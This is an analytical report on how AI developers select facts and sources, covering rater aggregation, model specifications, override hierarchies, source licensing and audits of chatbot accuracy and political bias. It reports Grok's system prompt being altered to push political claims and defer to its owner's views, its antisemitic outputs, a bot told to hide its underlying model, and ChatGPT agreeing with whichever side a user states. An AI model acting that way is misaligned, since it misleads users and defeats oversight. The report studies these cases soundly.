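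Σ (from *k* = 6 to 11) C(11, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(11 − *k*),

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters from 11. If each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time. With 101 such raters, the figure rises to about 98 percent. But if each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 25 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 percent.

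A developer can't tell from how often its raters agree whether they are usually right or usually wrong. Two independent raters who are each right with probability *p* agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 52 percent whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.4. To find out, the developer must check some of the answers by other means.

Shared sources make agreement even more misleading. If all 11 raters copy their answer from the same web page, and such pages are right 60 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 60 percent of the time. Agreement rises from 52 to 100 percent, while the majority's accuracy falls from 75 to 60 percent. Real raters do share sources, as OpenAI's trainers did when they relied on Wikipedia for most of SimpleQA. Pay can have a similar effect. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, reports that workers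 who fear losing pay suppress their own views and guess what the requester wants. If they all make the same guess, adding more raters provides little extra evidence.

The theorem's other assumptions fail for contested facts. It requires a single right answer, which the crime question lacks until someone chooses a measure. It also requires each rater to be right more often than wrong. When most people share a misconception, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

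In the 2022 pipelines, usually only one person judged each comparison, so there was no majority vote. OpenAI had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money, and at Anthropic the person having the conversation chose between the responses. A reward model combines many people's labels, but on different questions. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on labels from four-fifths of their raters and tested them on labels from the rest. The models predicted the unseen raters' preferences 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the raters they had learned from. They had evidently learned something the raters had in common, which could have been knowledge but could also have been similar taste or the shared instructions.

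### Whether to keep the disagreement

Combining raters' labels can produce a label that most raters did not choose. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski describes GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that raters labelled with emotions. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Two of the five raters chose approval, each alongside another emotion. The other three chose excitement and joy, admiration, and gratitude respectively. The dataset's makers kept any emotion that at least two raters had chosen, so the final label was approval alone. A language model trained on the final labels predicted them better than 87 percent of the raters did. In Kucharski's view, it had at best learned the makers' rule for combining labels. A strict majority rule would have left the comment without a label.

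Munir and colleagues argue that developers should preserve disagreement among raters, because averaging their labels silences minorities and discards information. They cite an experiment in which changing who sat on a simulated jury of raters altered 14 percent of verdicts on whether comments were toxic. They also cite a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable groups in Chicago, in which student raters saw less aggression than community members did. If students outnumbered community members, a majority vote would discard the judgement of the people who best understood the posts.

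This evidence is strongest for questions about offence, safety and emotion, where people's reactions are part of what the label should record. It gives much less reason to preserve raters' disagreement about a date or a dose. The review itself relies on a finding that volunteers with direct experience label specialist data 1.9 times as accurately as paid workers, a comparison that assumes some answers are right. The review also covers only seven conferences, which it says may tilt its sample towards Western and English-speaking research.

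Some disagreement is simply error. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed 10 researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of faulty labels, all of which could affect a claim that violent crime rose:

- **Error:** a rater misreads the table.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions don't specify which crime measure to use.
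- **Impossibility:** the output doesn't give the years it covers, so nobody can check it.
- **Subjectivity:** raters differ over how large a change must be to count as a rise.
- **Identity:** a rater submits a chatbot's verdict when the developer wanted a human one.

Each source of disagreement needs a different remedy. Retraining helps a careless rater but can't fix vague instructions. Managers often treat all disagreement as error and refuse to pay for the labels, according to research cited by Harvey and colleagues. Asking raters to label the same item again some weeks later could help separate careless mistakes from settled views, but only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language-technology research report doing so.

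The two teams differ most over subjectivity. Munir and colleagues would record the spread of answers, whereas Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions and better categories. Telling raters to count any increase above 1 percent as a rise would make the crime labels agree, but only because the person who wrote the instruction had already made the choice. That is reasonable if the developer wants raters to apply its own judgement, but not if it wants to learn what people mean by a rise, because the labels would no longer show that.

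### Who writes the instructions, and who does the work

Small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most labelling categories and instructions, according to *Reimagining Data Work* (2026). Developers now publish little about how raters apply them. Chalkidis found no further information in OpenAI's documents from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on how the company selected or trained raters. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, which list its data workers' tasks, outside platforms engage and manage those workers. Outsiders therefore know more about the 40 contractors of 2022 than about the people who rated later, far more capable models.

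The workforce has also divided by pay. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) describes how technology companies in richer countries typically outsource labelling to poorly paid workers elsewhere. For harder tasks, brokers recruit professionals. One of the largest brokers, Mercor, hired more than 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, reports that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour to doctors, while the average AI trainer earns $31 by the company's own figures. The experts write cases hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers.

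Raters' work has changed as well as their pay. A model can test whether code runs, but no comparable test exists for a financial analysis. AI companies have therefore paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article follows a laid-off content marketer, whom it calls Katya, who joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers, then long lists of what made those answers ideal. Reviewers then checked the results. Managers referred only to "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or why.

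The developer's reason for paying experts points to the evidence model. Someone in Katya's position can hardly represent the public, and she can apply the client's judgement only as far as the written instructions explain it. But paying experts doesn't guarantee expert evidence. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. One case can't show how common this is, but a rater under such a limit has good reason to trust the first source she finds. Mercor also told Mint that it had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI, so some of the judgements a client buys from professionals may come from a chatbot.

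### When a model does the grading

A developer can give an expert's criteria to an automated grader, which then scores far more outputs than any expert could read. Chalkidis finds that developers increasingly train on data generated by models. This can save money, and Coyne cites early studies in which training on a model's ratings worked about as well as training on human ratings, or better. In interviews with Harvey and colleagues, some researchers said that AI raters made fewer errors than people, but that the errors were harder to explain.

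People often check a model's labels. Munir and colleagues report that these checkers tend to confirm a plausible label because disagreeing takes more work, and that they can only make spot checks when there are millions of items. A person's approval may therefore add little independent evidence. Asking the same model 11 times doesn't produce 11 independent judgements either, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes. Different models may also make the same mistakes if they learned from similar text.

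A grader has no authority of its own, since nobody chose it to represent them. Coyne examines the question through Constitutional AI, a method in which a model grades outputs against written principles. The designers choose the principles, so the grader extends their judgement. It also supplies a kind of evidence, from its training text, about what the words in the principles mean. If a representative group wrote the principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, the grader would extend that group's judgement instead. In either case, the decision about what to reward rests with the people who write the standard, choose the grader and can overrule it.

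Suppose a criminologist working through a broker writes the criterion "uses the FBI's recorded figures", and an automated grader applies it to 50,000 outputs. She meant it for questions about police records, and she never sees the answers about victims that the grader marks down. According to Coyne, deferring to experts can shift some responsibility to them, because the developer had good reason not to interfere. But the criminologist wrote only one sentence, and the developer chose to apply it everywhere. Coyne also suggests that it may be better to keep responsibility with developers, so that someone answers for the harm. For that to work, the developer would need to record who wrote each criterion, which questions it was meant for and who approved its wider use.

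## What do developers publish about how they choose facts, and who can override it?

Developers rarely publish a record of that kind. OpenAI and Anthropic do each publish a model specification, a written statement of how their models should behave, with rules on evidence, disagreement and politics. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its a constitution. Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI publish less, or publish something different.

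### Who writes the rules

OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people to read. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of employees have written parts of the text. Many more comment, including lawyers and communications staff, before a group from several departments approves the final version. OpenAI doesn't name the approvers or explain how they settle disagreements.

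OpenAI keeps the Model Spec in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as it announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Its *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026. The revision of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, among other changes. The note gives no reason for the clarification, and readers have to compare the new version with the previous one to find out what it was.

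Anthropic's document first became public in late 2025, when a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long statement of its values that was not in its system prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Anthropic released the full text in January 2026.

Anthropic treats *Claude's constitution* (2026) as the final authority on its vision for Claude, and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with it. It also promises to report where Claude's behaviour departs from what Anthropic intended, for example in the system cards it issues with new models. Anthropic names Askell and Joe Carlsmith as the main writers of the text, which also had contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. OpenAI offers a better public history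 of its edits than Anthropic does.

Anthropic also uses the constitution directly in training. Claude generates training data from it, according to the company's post *Claude's new constitution*, and Anthropic uses it to rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. A sentence in the constitution can therefore affect which answers training rewards, much like a criterion in an automated grader.

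### The crime question under both sets of rules

General rules only partly settle how a model should answer a question such as whether US violent crime rose between 2020 and 2023. For factual questions, the October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls for "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and for emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support. OpenAI doesn't define a reliable source. The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics would both qualify on any ordinary reading, but their figures disagree on whether violent crime rose.

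OpenAI tells the model to give each perspective on a topic attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. Acceptance and evidential support can differ, as polls about crime show, and OpenAI doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. OpenAI gives more useful guidance here when it tells the model to state its assumptions and not to change the factual part of an answer to suit an opinion the user has revealed. A model that followed all of these rules would probably report both measures.

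The rules help less when the user insists on a one-word answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a moral question and demands "Yes" or "No". OpenAI marks the plain "Yes" as correct and the long discussion as a violation. A model that answered a question about crime this way would have to choose a measure of crime without telling the user.

OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the earlier calculation, this means the benefit *b* of a right answer and the loss *c* from a wrong one are both greater than zero. The threshold *c*/(*b* + *c*) could still be 1 percent or 99 percent, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are. OpenAI asks for more caution when the stakes are high, but tells the model to avoid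 percentages unless someone requests them. Most users therefore won't get the numerical estimate that Richard Jeffrey wanted scientists to report.

The Model Spec does favor one source over another in an example where a user asks for the population of Paraguay. OpenAI approves the answer 6,972,807, which the model finds on Worldometer, a statistics website that draws on United Nations data. OpenAI marks 6,109,644, from Paraguay's 2022 census, as a violation on the ground that the information is probably out of date. But the first figure is 14 percent higher, and a country is very unlikely to grow that much in little more than two years, so most of the gap must come from the choice of source. OpenAI presumably meant to teach the model when to search the web, not to rank Worldometer above a national census, but a model or a grader could learn either lesson from the example.

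Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. In the constitution, it asks Claude to hold back its own opinions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It also accepts that seeking the truth can mean disagreeing with experts, so the crime figures would not settle the matter just by being official. Claude would still have to decide whether two sound measures of different things count as ambiguous evidence, but here again it would probably report both.

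Both companies leave the choice of particular sources to guidance outside these documents. The text Weiss extracted mentions separate guidelines on how to weigh search results of differing reliability. The constitution doesn't reproduce those guidelines, which would come closer to a list of fact anchors than anything it contains. OpenAI acknowledges that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, but promises that the public text is consistent with the behaviour it intends.

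### A question that both companies answer in advance

Both companies have directly addressed the contested factual question of whether their models are conscious. OpenAI tells its models to make no confident claim either way and, if pressed, to acknowledge the debate. It chose this default because it believes the answer reflects the scientific consensus, is safer for users who are learning about AI, and is easy for researchers to remove. Only the first reason supports the answer's accuracy. The other two are practical, and OpenAI deserves credit for stating them openly.

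Anthropic also treats the question as open, but says more about what might follow. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company entertains the possibility of "some kind of consciousness or moral status". *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following* quotes a passage saying that Anthropic wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss the likelihood that Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for their own sake. A scientist who thinks present models clearly lack consciousness could object to both companies' defaults, but neither company has described a way for that scientist to get them changed, beyond sending comments.

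### Who can set a rule aside

OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. Root rules come from the Model Spec and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. Rules that OpenAI can vary through its own system messages rank next, followed by the instructions of developers (here, the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) and then those of users. Guidelines rank last because even the context of a conversation can override them.

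| Rule in the October 2025 edition | Level | Who can set it aside in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Treat people fairly, whatever their demographic group | Root | Nobody |
| Leave definitive medical, legal and financial advice to professionals | Developer | OpenAI or a business, but not a user |
| Take an objective point of view | User | OpenAI, a business or a user, by explicit instruction |
| Do not lie | User | OpenAI, a business or a user, by explicit instruction |
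| Do not avoid a topic because it is controversial | Guideline | Any of them, even by implication |
| Express uncertainty | Guideline | Any of them, even by implication |

The rules that matter most for facts are thus among the easiest to override. In OpenAI's example, a business instructs its chatbot to argue against affirmative action, and a user who may not know about the instruction asks what the chatbot believes. A campaign could similarly instruct a chatbot to answer every question about crime using only the FBI's figures. OpenAI defends requiring an explicit instruction on the grounds that this makes a change of factual stance "transparent and legible". The change is legible to the business that writes the instruction, but the user may never see the instruction because the model keeps it private by default.

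OpenAI makes a stronger promise for its own product, ChatGPT, saying it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity. It also rules out adapting ChatGPT to a region in ways that override any rule above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. A government could therefore, in principle, change what ChatGPT tells people in its territory by passing a law. OpenAI commits to being more open about significant changes of this kind, especially when they affect fundamental rights. The rule against avoiding controversial topics has less protection because it is only a guideline. Its main example is a full account of the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square. Without this guideline, a model could evade the subject, though the separate rule against misleading omissions would still count against doing so.

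Anthropic gives businesses less room than OpenAI does to have a model deceive people. In one OpenAI example, a business tells its bot to hide that it is built on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" when a user asks. Anthropic lets a business keep the underlying model confidential, but does not let Claude deny being Claude. Anthropic treats honesty as close to an absolute rule, though a business can restrict Claude's topics or ask for one-sided persuasive writing.

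Neither company claims that its model always follows its published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Publishing the rules still lets outsiders check whether models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, audits whether a developer's written specification, its model's outputs and its model's verdicts as a judge are consistent.

### What Google, Meta and xAI publish

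In its much shorter published guidelines for the Gemini app, Google says Gemini should avoid factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. Its example is medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus. If a user asks for an opinion on a political subject without sharing their own, Gemini should give a range of views.

Meta has published broad aims and usage rules for its models. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had leaned left on debated topics and that it wanted its own to articulate both sides of a contentious issue. More detailed rules became public in August 2025, when Reuters reported on a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages, which Meta confirmed was authentic. Among other things, it allowed Meta's chatbots to make false statements about public figures if they also made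 clear that the statements were untrue. Staff from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering teams had approved the document. Neither Google nor Meta appears to publish a history of changes comparable to OpenAI's.

xAI has published system prompts for its chatbot, Grok, on GitHub since May 2025. These are more explicit about sources than either long specification. A version from July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. Anyone can see when xAI edits the published files. But the files don't cover the ratings and answer keys behind the model.

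### What money has to do with sources

A developer needs access to a source before a model can rely on it, and access increasingly depends on contracts. OpenAI has signed licences with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times*, News Corp and other publishers. These deals typically let ChatGPT show summaries or quotations with links, and some also let OpenAI train models on the content. The companies announce the partnerships but rarely disclose the terms. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the agreement with News Corp, its owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon has a licence with *The New York Times*, and in December 2025 Meta announced agreements with outlets as different as CNN, Fox News and *Le Monde*.

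A licence could affect what a model treats as fact by making one newspaper's account available while another's stays behind a paywall. It could also affect which account a user sees first. In May 2024 *Adweek* reported on a leaked OpenAI pitch that offered participating publishers priority placement in ChatGPT's answers. The pitch doesn't establish how ChatGPT ranks sources now, and OpenAI has told publishers that nobody can guarantee a top position in its search results. In the Model Spec, OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. Outsiders can't check whether the ranking system meets that commitment, because OpenAI describes the ranking factors only in general terms, such as reliability and relevance.

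Wikipedia is different because anyone may reuse its text under a free licence. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs it, sells companies fast and reliable delivery of the content through Wikimedia Enterprise. In January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, alongside Google. The fees in individual contracts are private. The payments don't buy influence over articles, but the service makes it cheaper and easier for developers to keep using a source that already dominates benchmarks such as SimpleQA.

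Google has published the most about ranking. Its guidelines for the people who assess search results run to well over 150 pages and explain how to judge a website's expertise and trustworthiness. On subjects such as health, Google instructs assessors to expect high-quality pages to agree with well-established expert consensus. It uses the assessments to evaluate its ranking systems, not to rank individual pages, so the guidelines describe what Google wants from those systems but not how they calculate rankings. The AI answers in Google Search draw on the same systems, so a rule written for lists of links can help determine a single paragraph that many people will read instead of the links.

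### The Grok episodes

In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found that it had been told to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added the line without asking, and the company removed it.

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed at once because the remarks appeared even in reply to a question about baseball. xAI announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company acknowledged that the person had bypassed its review process, but did not name them or publish the altered text. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock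 monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub.

The July episode followed Musk's public complaints about Grok's sources. In June, Grok had told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly since 2016. Musk called this "objectively false" and accused Grok of parroting the legacy media. In early July, xAI added the line about media bias to the published prompt, and an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Users spread screenshots, and xAI deleted posts, suspended the bot's replies and removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

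Many people blamed that line, but xAI gave another explanation on 12 July. It said an update on the night of 7 July had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and another not to fear offending the politically correct. The company said it had removed instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible. It named no individual and did not release the tests, so outsiders can't tell how much the published line contributed. The explanation also exposed a weakness in xAI's remedy from May, since publishing a prompt file doesn't help much if other code can add instructions that the file doesn't contain.

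xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and within a day users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering contested questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and the steps Grok displayed included a search for Musk's views. Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, and suspected that the model had inferred it from information about who owned xAI. The company largely confirmed this on 15 July. It added an instruction that answers should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the new wording. A model can therefore come to treat a source as authoritative without its developer having chosen that source. In this case the behaviour was easy to find because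 Grok displayed its searches.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopaedia that xAI launched in October 2025, has spread beyond the company's own products. Grok, xAI's model, writes and checks the articles, many of which began as adapted copies of Wikipedia's. Readers can suggest corrections, but Grok decides whether to accept them. If Grok cites Grokipedia, it is supporting one of its outputs with another, so the citation adds much less evidence than it seems to.

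In January 2026 *The Guardian* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to a little over a dozen questions, including some about Iranian institutions. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, later found Grokipedia in about 263,000 of 13.6 million ChatGPT responses (about 2 percent) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (about 21 percent). These counts don't measure errors, since a cited article may be accurate. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that its search draws on a broad range of sources and viewpoints and shows its citations. xAI responded with "Legacy Media Lies", and neither company announced a correction.

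### Should developers decide?

Developers can't avoid choosing sources. A developer that refused to pick them would still train its model on whatever text was most common, and its search system would still rank some pages above others. Developers also have the clearest responsibility for the product, because they can fix it and they face the complaints and lawsuits when it fails. They know better than outsiders how a new rule will affect a model, partly from failures such as xAI's in July 2025. But their expertise in machine learning doesn't extend to crime statistics or medicine, so it is a better reason to let them carry out decisions about facts than to let them make every one.

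Developers can also compare themselves to editors. Newspapers and encyclopaedias choose their sources without asking the public, and few people would prefer a government office to choose instead. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a social media company engages in protected expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers have similar protection. Even strong protection from the state would not show that developers had chosen well.

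OpenAI gives businesses wide freedom partly because it trusts that those which restrict users too much "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition works for restrictions that users can see, such as a refusal. It works badly for a choice of crime data series, because the answer looks equally complete either way. It works even less well when users talking to Fred don't know which company's model they are using, as may be the case. Rival chatbots also share sources, so a person who checks ChatGPT against Claude learns little if both have relied on the same Wikipedia article.

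The main objection to developer discretion is scale. OpenAI's systems alone serve hundreds of millions of people, so one default can mislead more readers than any newspaper, in private conversations where no other reader will notice the mistake. At xAI, a single employee changed what Grok told the public about South Africa. OpenAI's wider review makes that less likely, but everyone with a vote on the final text works for OpenAI. They share an interest in what the company calls its "license to operate", which could lead them to avoid an accurate answer that offends a powerful government.

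The arguments for discretion are good reasons to let developers choose, but much weaker reasons to keep the choices private. Competition in particular requires users to know what they are choosing between. Wikipedia's volunteers maintain a public list of frequently disputed sources, with a verdict on each and links to the arguments behind it. A developer could publish something similar for the questions on which its anchors matter most. It would have to leave out some details, since spammers would exploit an exact ranking formula and publishers might object to releasing contract terms. An entry on violent crime would need only the measure the model uses by default, the reason for preferring it, and the name of the team that decided, none of which would reveal the formula or the contract terms.

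## How can outsiders test which facts and sources a model relies on?

Until developers publish such entries, outsiders have to infer a model's defaults from its answers. Anyone can ask a chatbot the crime question 50 times in different words and count how often the FBI's figures come up. Auditors do this on a larger scale, mostly in three ways. They score answers against an answer key, make the same request from opposite political sides and compare the replies, or check the sources that a model cites.

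All three methods test the finished product, so they may not show where an error came from. If a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline, the error may come from the pretraining text, post-training, the system prompt or a page that the search engine returned. To isolate the effect of post-training, a researcher needs copies of the same model from before and after it. Some open models come in both versions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release both for their leading models.

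### Scoring answers against a key

Forum AI, a company founded in 2025 to evaluate models, released one of the largest audits of this kind in May 2026. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports that the company collected 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health and other subjects. Former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and other experts from both US parties defined a good answer, and Forum AI adjusted its automated graders until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86 percent of the time. The graders found at least one factual error in about 30 percent of answers. The share was 9 percent for ChatGPT, 25 for Gemini, 41 for Claude and 43 for Grok.

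The 86 percent figure can't be turned into a margin of error. If the graders wrongly flagged 14 percent of sound answers and missed 14 percent of faulty ones, every model's recorded error rate would be at least 14 percent. ChatGPT's was 9 percent, so the graders must make the two kinds of mistake at other rates. If they wrongly flagged 8 percent of sound answers and missed no faulty ones, nearly nine-tenths of ChatGPT's recorded errors would be false alarms, compared with only about one in nine of Grok's. Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, and the other three developers did not comment, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

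Forum AI found errors in nearly 36 percent of answers to election questions. Other auditors found far lower error rates. Researchers for Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that studies democracy, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 5.1 percent of the answers collected in October contained a clear factual error. States United, another nonprofit, gathered nearly a thousand answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in six swing states. According to CyberScoop, the two had error rates of 8.2 and 6.9 percent in 2025, and zero in a 2026 follow-up in three of the states.

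Forum AI tested eight models and announced on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterm elections, that almost 40 percent of their answers had an error. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that AFP, the news agency that reported the result, did not give the number of questions or the scoring method.

| Test of election answers | Products | What counted | Share of answers |
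|---|---|---|---|
| States United, 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | Verifiable factual error | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United, 2026 | The same two, in three states | Verifiable factual error | None |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Seven chatbots | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | Four chatbots | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, November 2026 | Eight models | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |

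Answer length alone could produce a spread this wide. If each claim in an answer has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99^*n*, or about 5 percent for 5 claims and 39 percent for 50. The real answers may not have differed that much in length, and the questions and graders differed too. Still, an error rate per answer means little unless the auditor also reports how many claims an answer contains. Such a rate also counts a share price that is off by a few dollars the same as a missed voting deadline.

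The ranking of models is more consistent across tests than the percentages. On questions about how to vote, IFPG found wrong or outdated information in one in three of Claude's answers and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Forum AI found a similar gap across all subjects. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run some of its tests through a programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared the interface with the ordinary website and got similar results. Microsoft, whose Copilot was wrong or out of date on one voting question in four, said it had since improved its answers. A low error rate can also hide omissions. States United's *AI and Elections* calls the two products' replies incomplete and inconsistent even as their accuracy improves.

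An accuracy test on fresh news largely measures a chatbot's search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February. The chatbots gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600, or about 12 percent. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, three language models sorted the errors into eight types, and failure to find relevant material and one other type made up more than 70 percent of them. Accuracy was about 90 percent in five of the BBC's regional services and 79 percent in Hindi. An auditor who saw only the Hindi score might blame the model's training, though much of the problem could be what the search engine finds. Asking the same questions with search switched off would help separate the two causes.

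Test results also depend on how the questions are worded. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tests models with neutral questions, leading questions and requests from users who want to spread a falsehood. Critics say that the last two provoke errors. The company replies in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that real users ask such things. That is true, but the overall error rate depends on the mix of prompts, so the rates for each type are more useful.

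### How firm is a gap between left and right?

Just Facts, a US research institute, tested whether AI models repeat more falsehoods from the left or from the right. Its president, James Agresti, gives the results in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). Just Facts wrote 100 multiple-choice questions and put them to paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude, using new accounts so that the models could not adapt to a known user. It set its analysis plan before asking any questions.

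One question is whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation. Donald Trump has said it does, but the answer key ranks it fifth among 36 developed countries in 2020. Another question is whether government funding per college student has risen since 2000, after inflation. According to the answer key, it has risen by 31 percent. Just Facts attributes the opposite claim to Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders, and says they counted only state and local money.

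ChatGPT correctly answered 94 percent of questions about falsehoods from the right and 75 percent of those about falsehoods from the left. Gemini scored 91 and 76 percent, Claude 91 and 81, and Grok 73 and 84. By Just Facts' own calculation, only ChatGPT's gap is statistically significant.

These percentages fit only one division of the 100 questions: 33 aimed at falsehoods from the right and 67 at falsehoods from the left. ChatGPT therefore got 31 of 33 and 50 of 67 right, a gap of 19.3 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

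√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares answered correctly and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of questions. Here it comes to about 6.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 13.2 points either way, so the gap could plausibly be anything from 6 to 33 points.

That margin accounts for chance but not for errors in the answer key. A critic might show, for example, that some of the keys should have accepted a different answer.

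| Change to the key | Right's falsehoods | Left's falsehoods | Gap in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 of 33 | 50 of 67 | 19.3 | 6.1 to 32.5 |
| Three answers on the left's falsehoods become correct | 31 of 33 | 53 of 67 | 14.8 | 2.1 to 27.5 |
| Five become correct | 31 of 33 | 55 of 67 | 11.8 | −0.4 to 24.1 |
| Two become correct, and one on the right's falsehoods becomes wrong | 30 of 33 | 52 of 67 | 13.3 | −0.7 to 27.3 |

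Changing three of the 100 keys can therefore make the interval include zero. The intervals are rough because ChatGPT made only two errors in the smaller group. Fisher's exact test suits small counts better. If the model were equally accurate on both sides, the probability of a difference at least this extreme would be about 0.03 by this test. After the change in the second row, that probability is about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Changes in the other direction would widen the gap.

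At least one answer in the key is open to dispute. Just Facts asked whether the total death rate in the main Pfizer and Moderna vaccine trials was higher among people who took the vaccine or the placebo. Its answer is "About the same", because the rate was 13 percent higher in the vaccine group but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude answered "Vaccine" and was marked wrong. Someone who reads the question as asking which recorded rate was higher would mark Claude right, since the question doesn't mention significance. This affects Claude's score but not ChatGPT's, and there is no sign yet that ChatGPT's errors come from similar disputes. Just Facts has published every question, response and supporting document, so sceptics can check the marking themselves.

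The comparison between models is better evidence of a political difference than any one model's gap, because the 67 questions about the left's falsehoods may have been harder. Grok answered the same questions and leaned 11 points the other way, so difficulty can't explain why the models differ.

### Swapping the political side

Paired prompts let an auditor test a model without an answer key. The auditor writes two requests that differ only in political direction and checks whether the model treats them alike. Forum AI gave the four chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever it received, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements and endorsed neither. The first statement alone would not have distinguished ChatGPT's habit of agreeing from Grok's fixed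 stance, because both models endorsed it.

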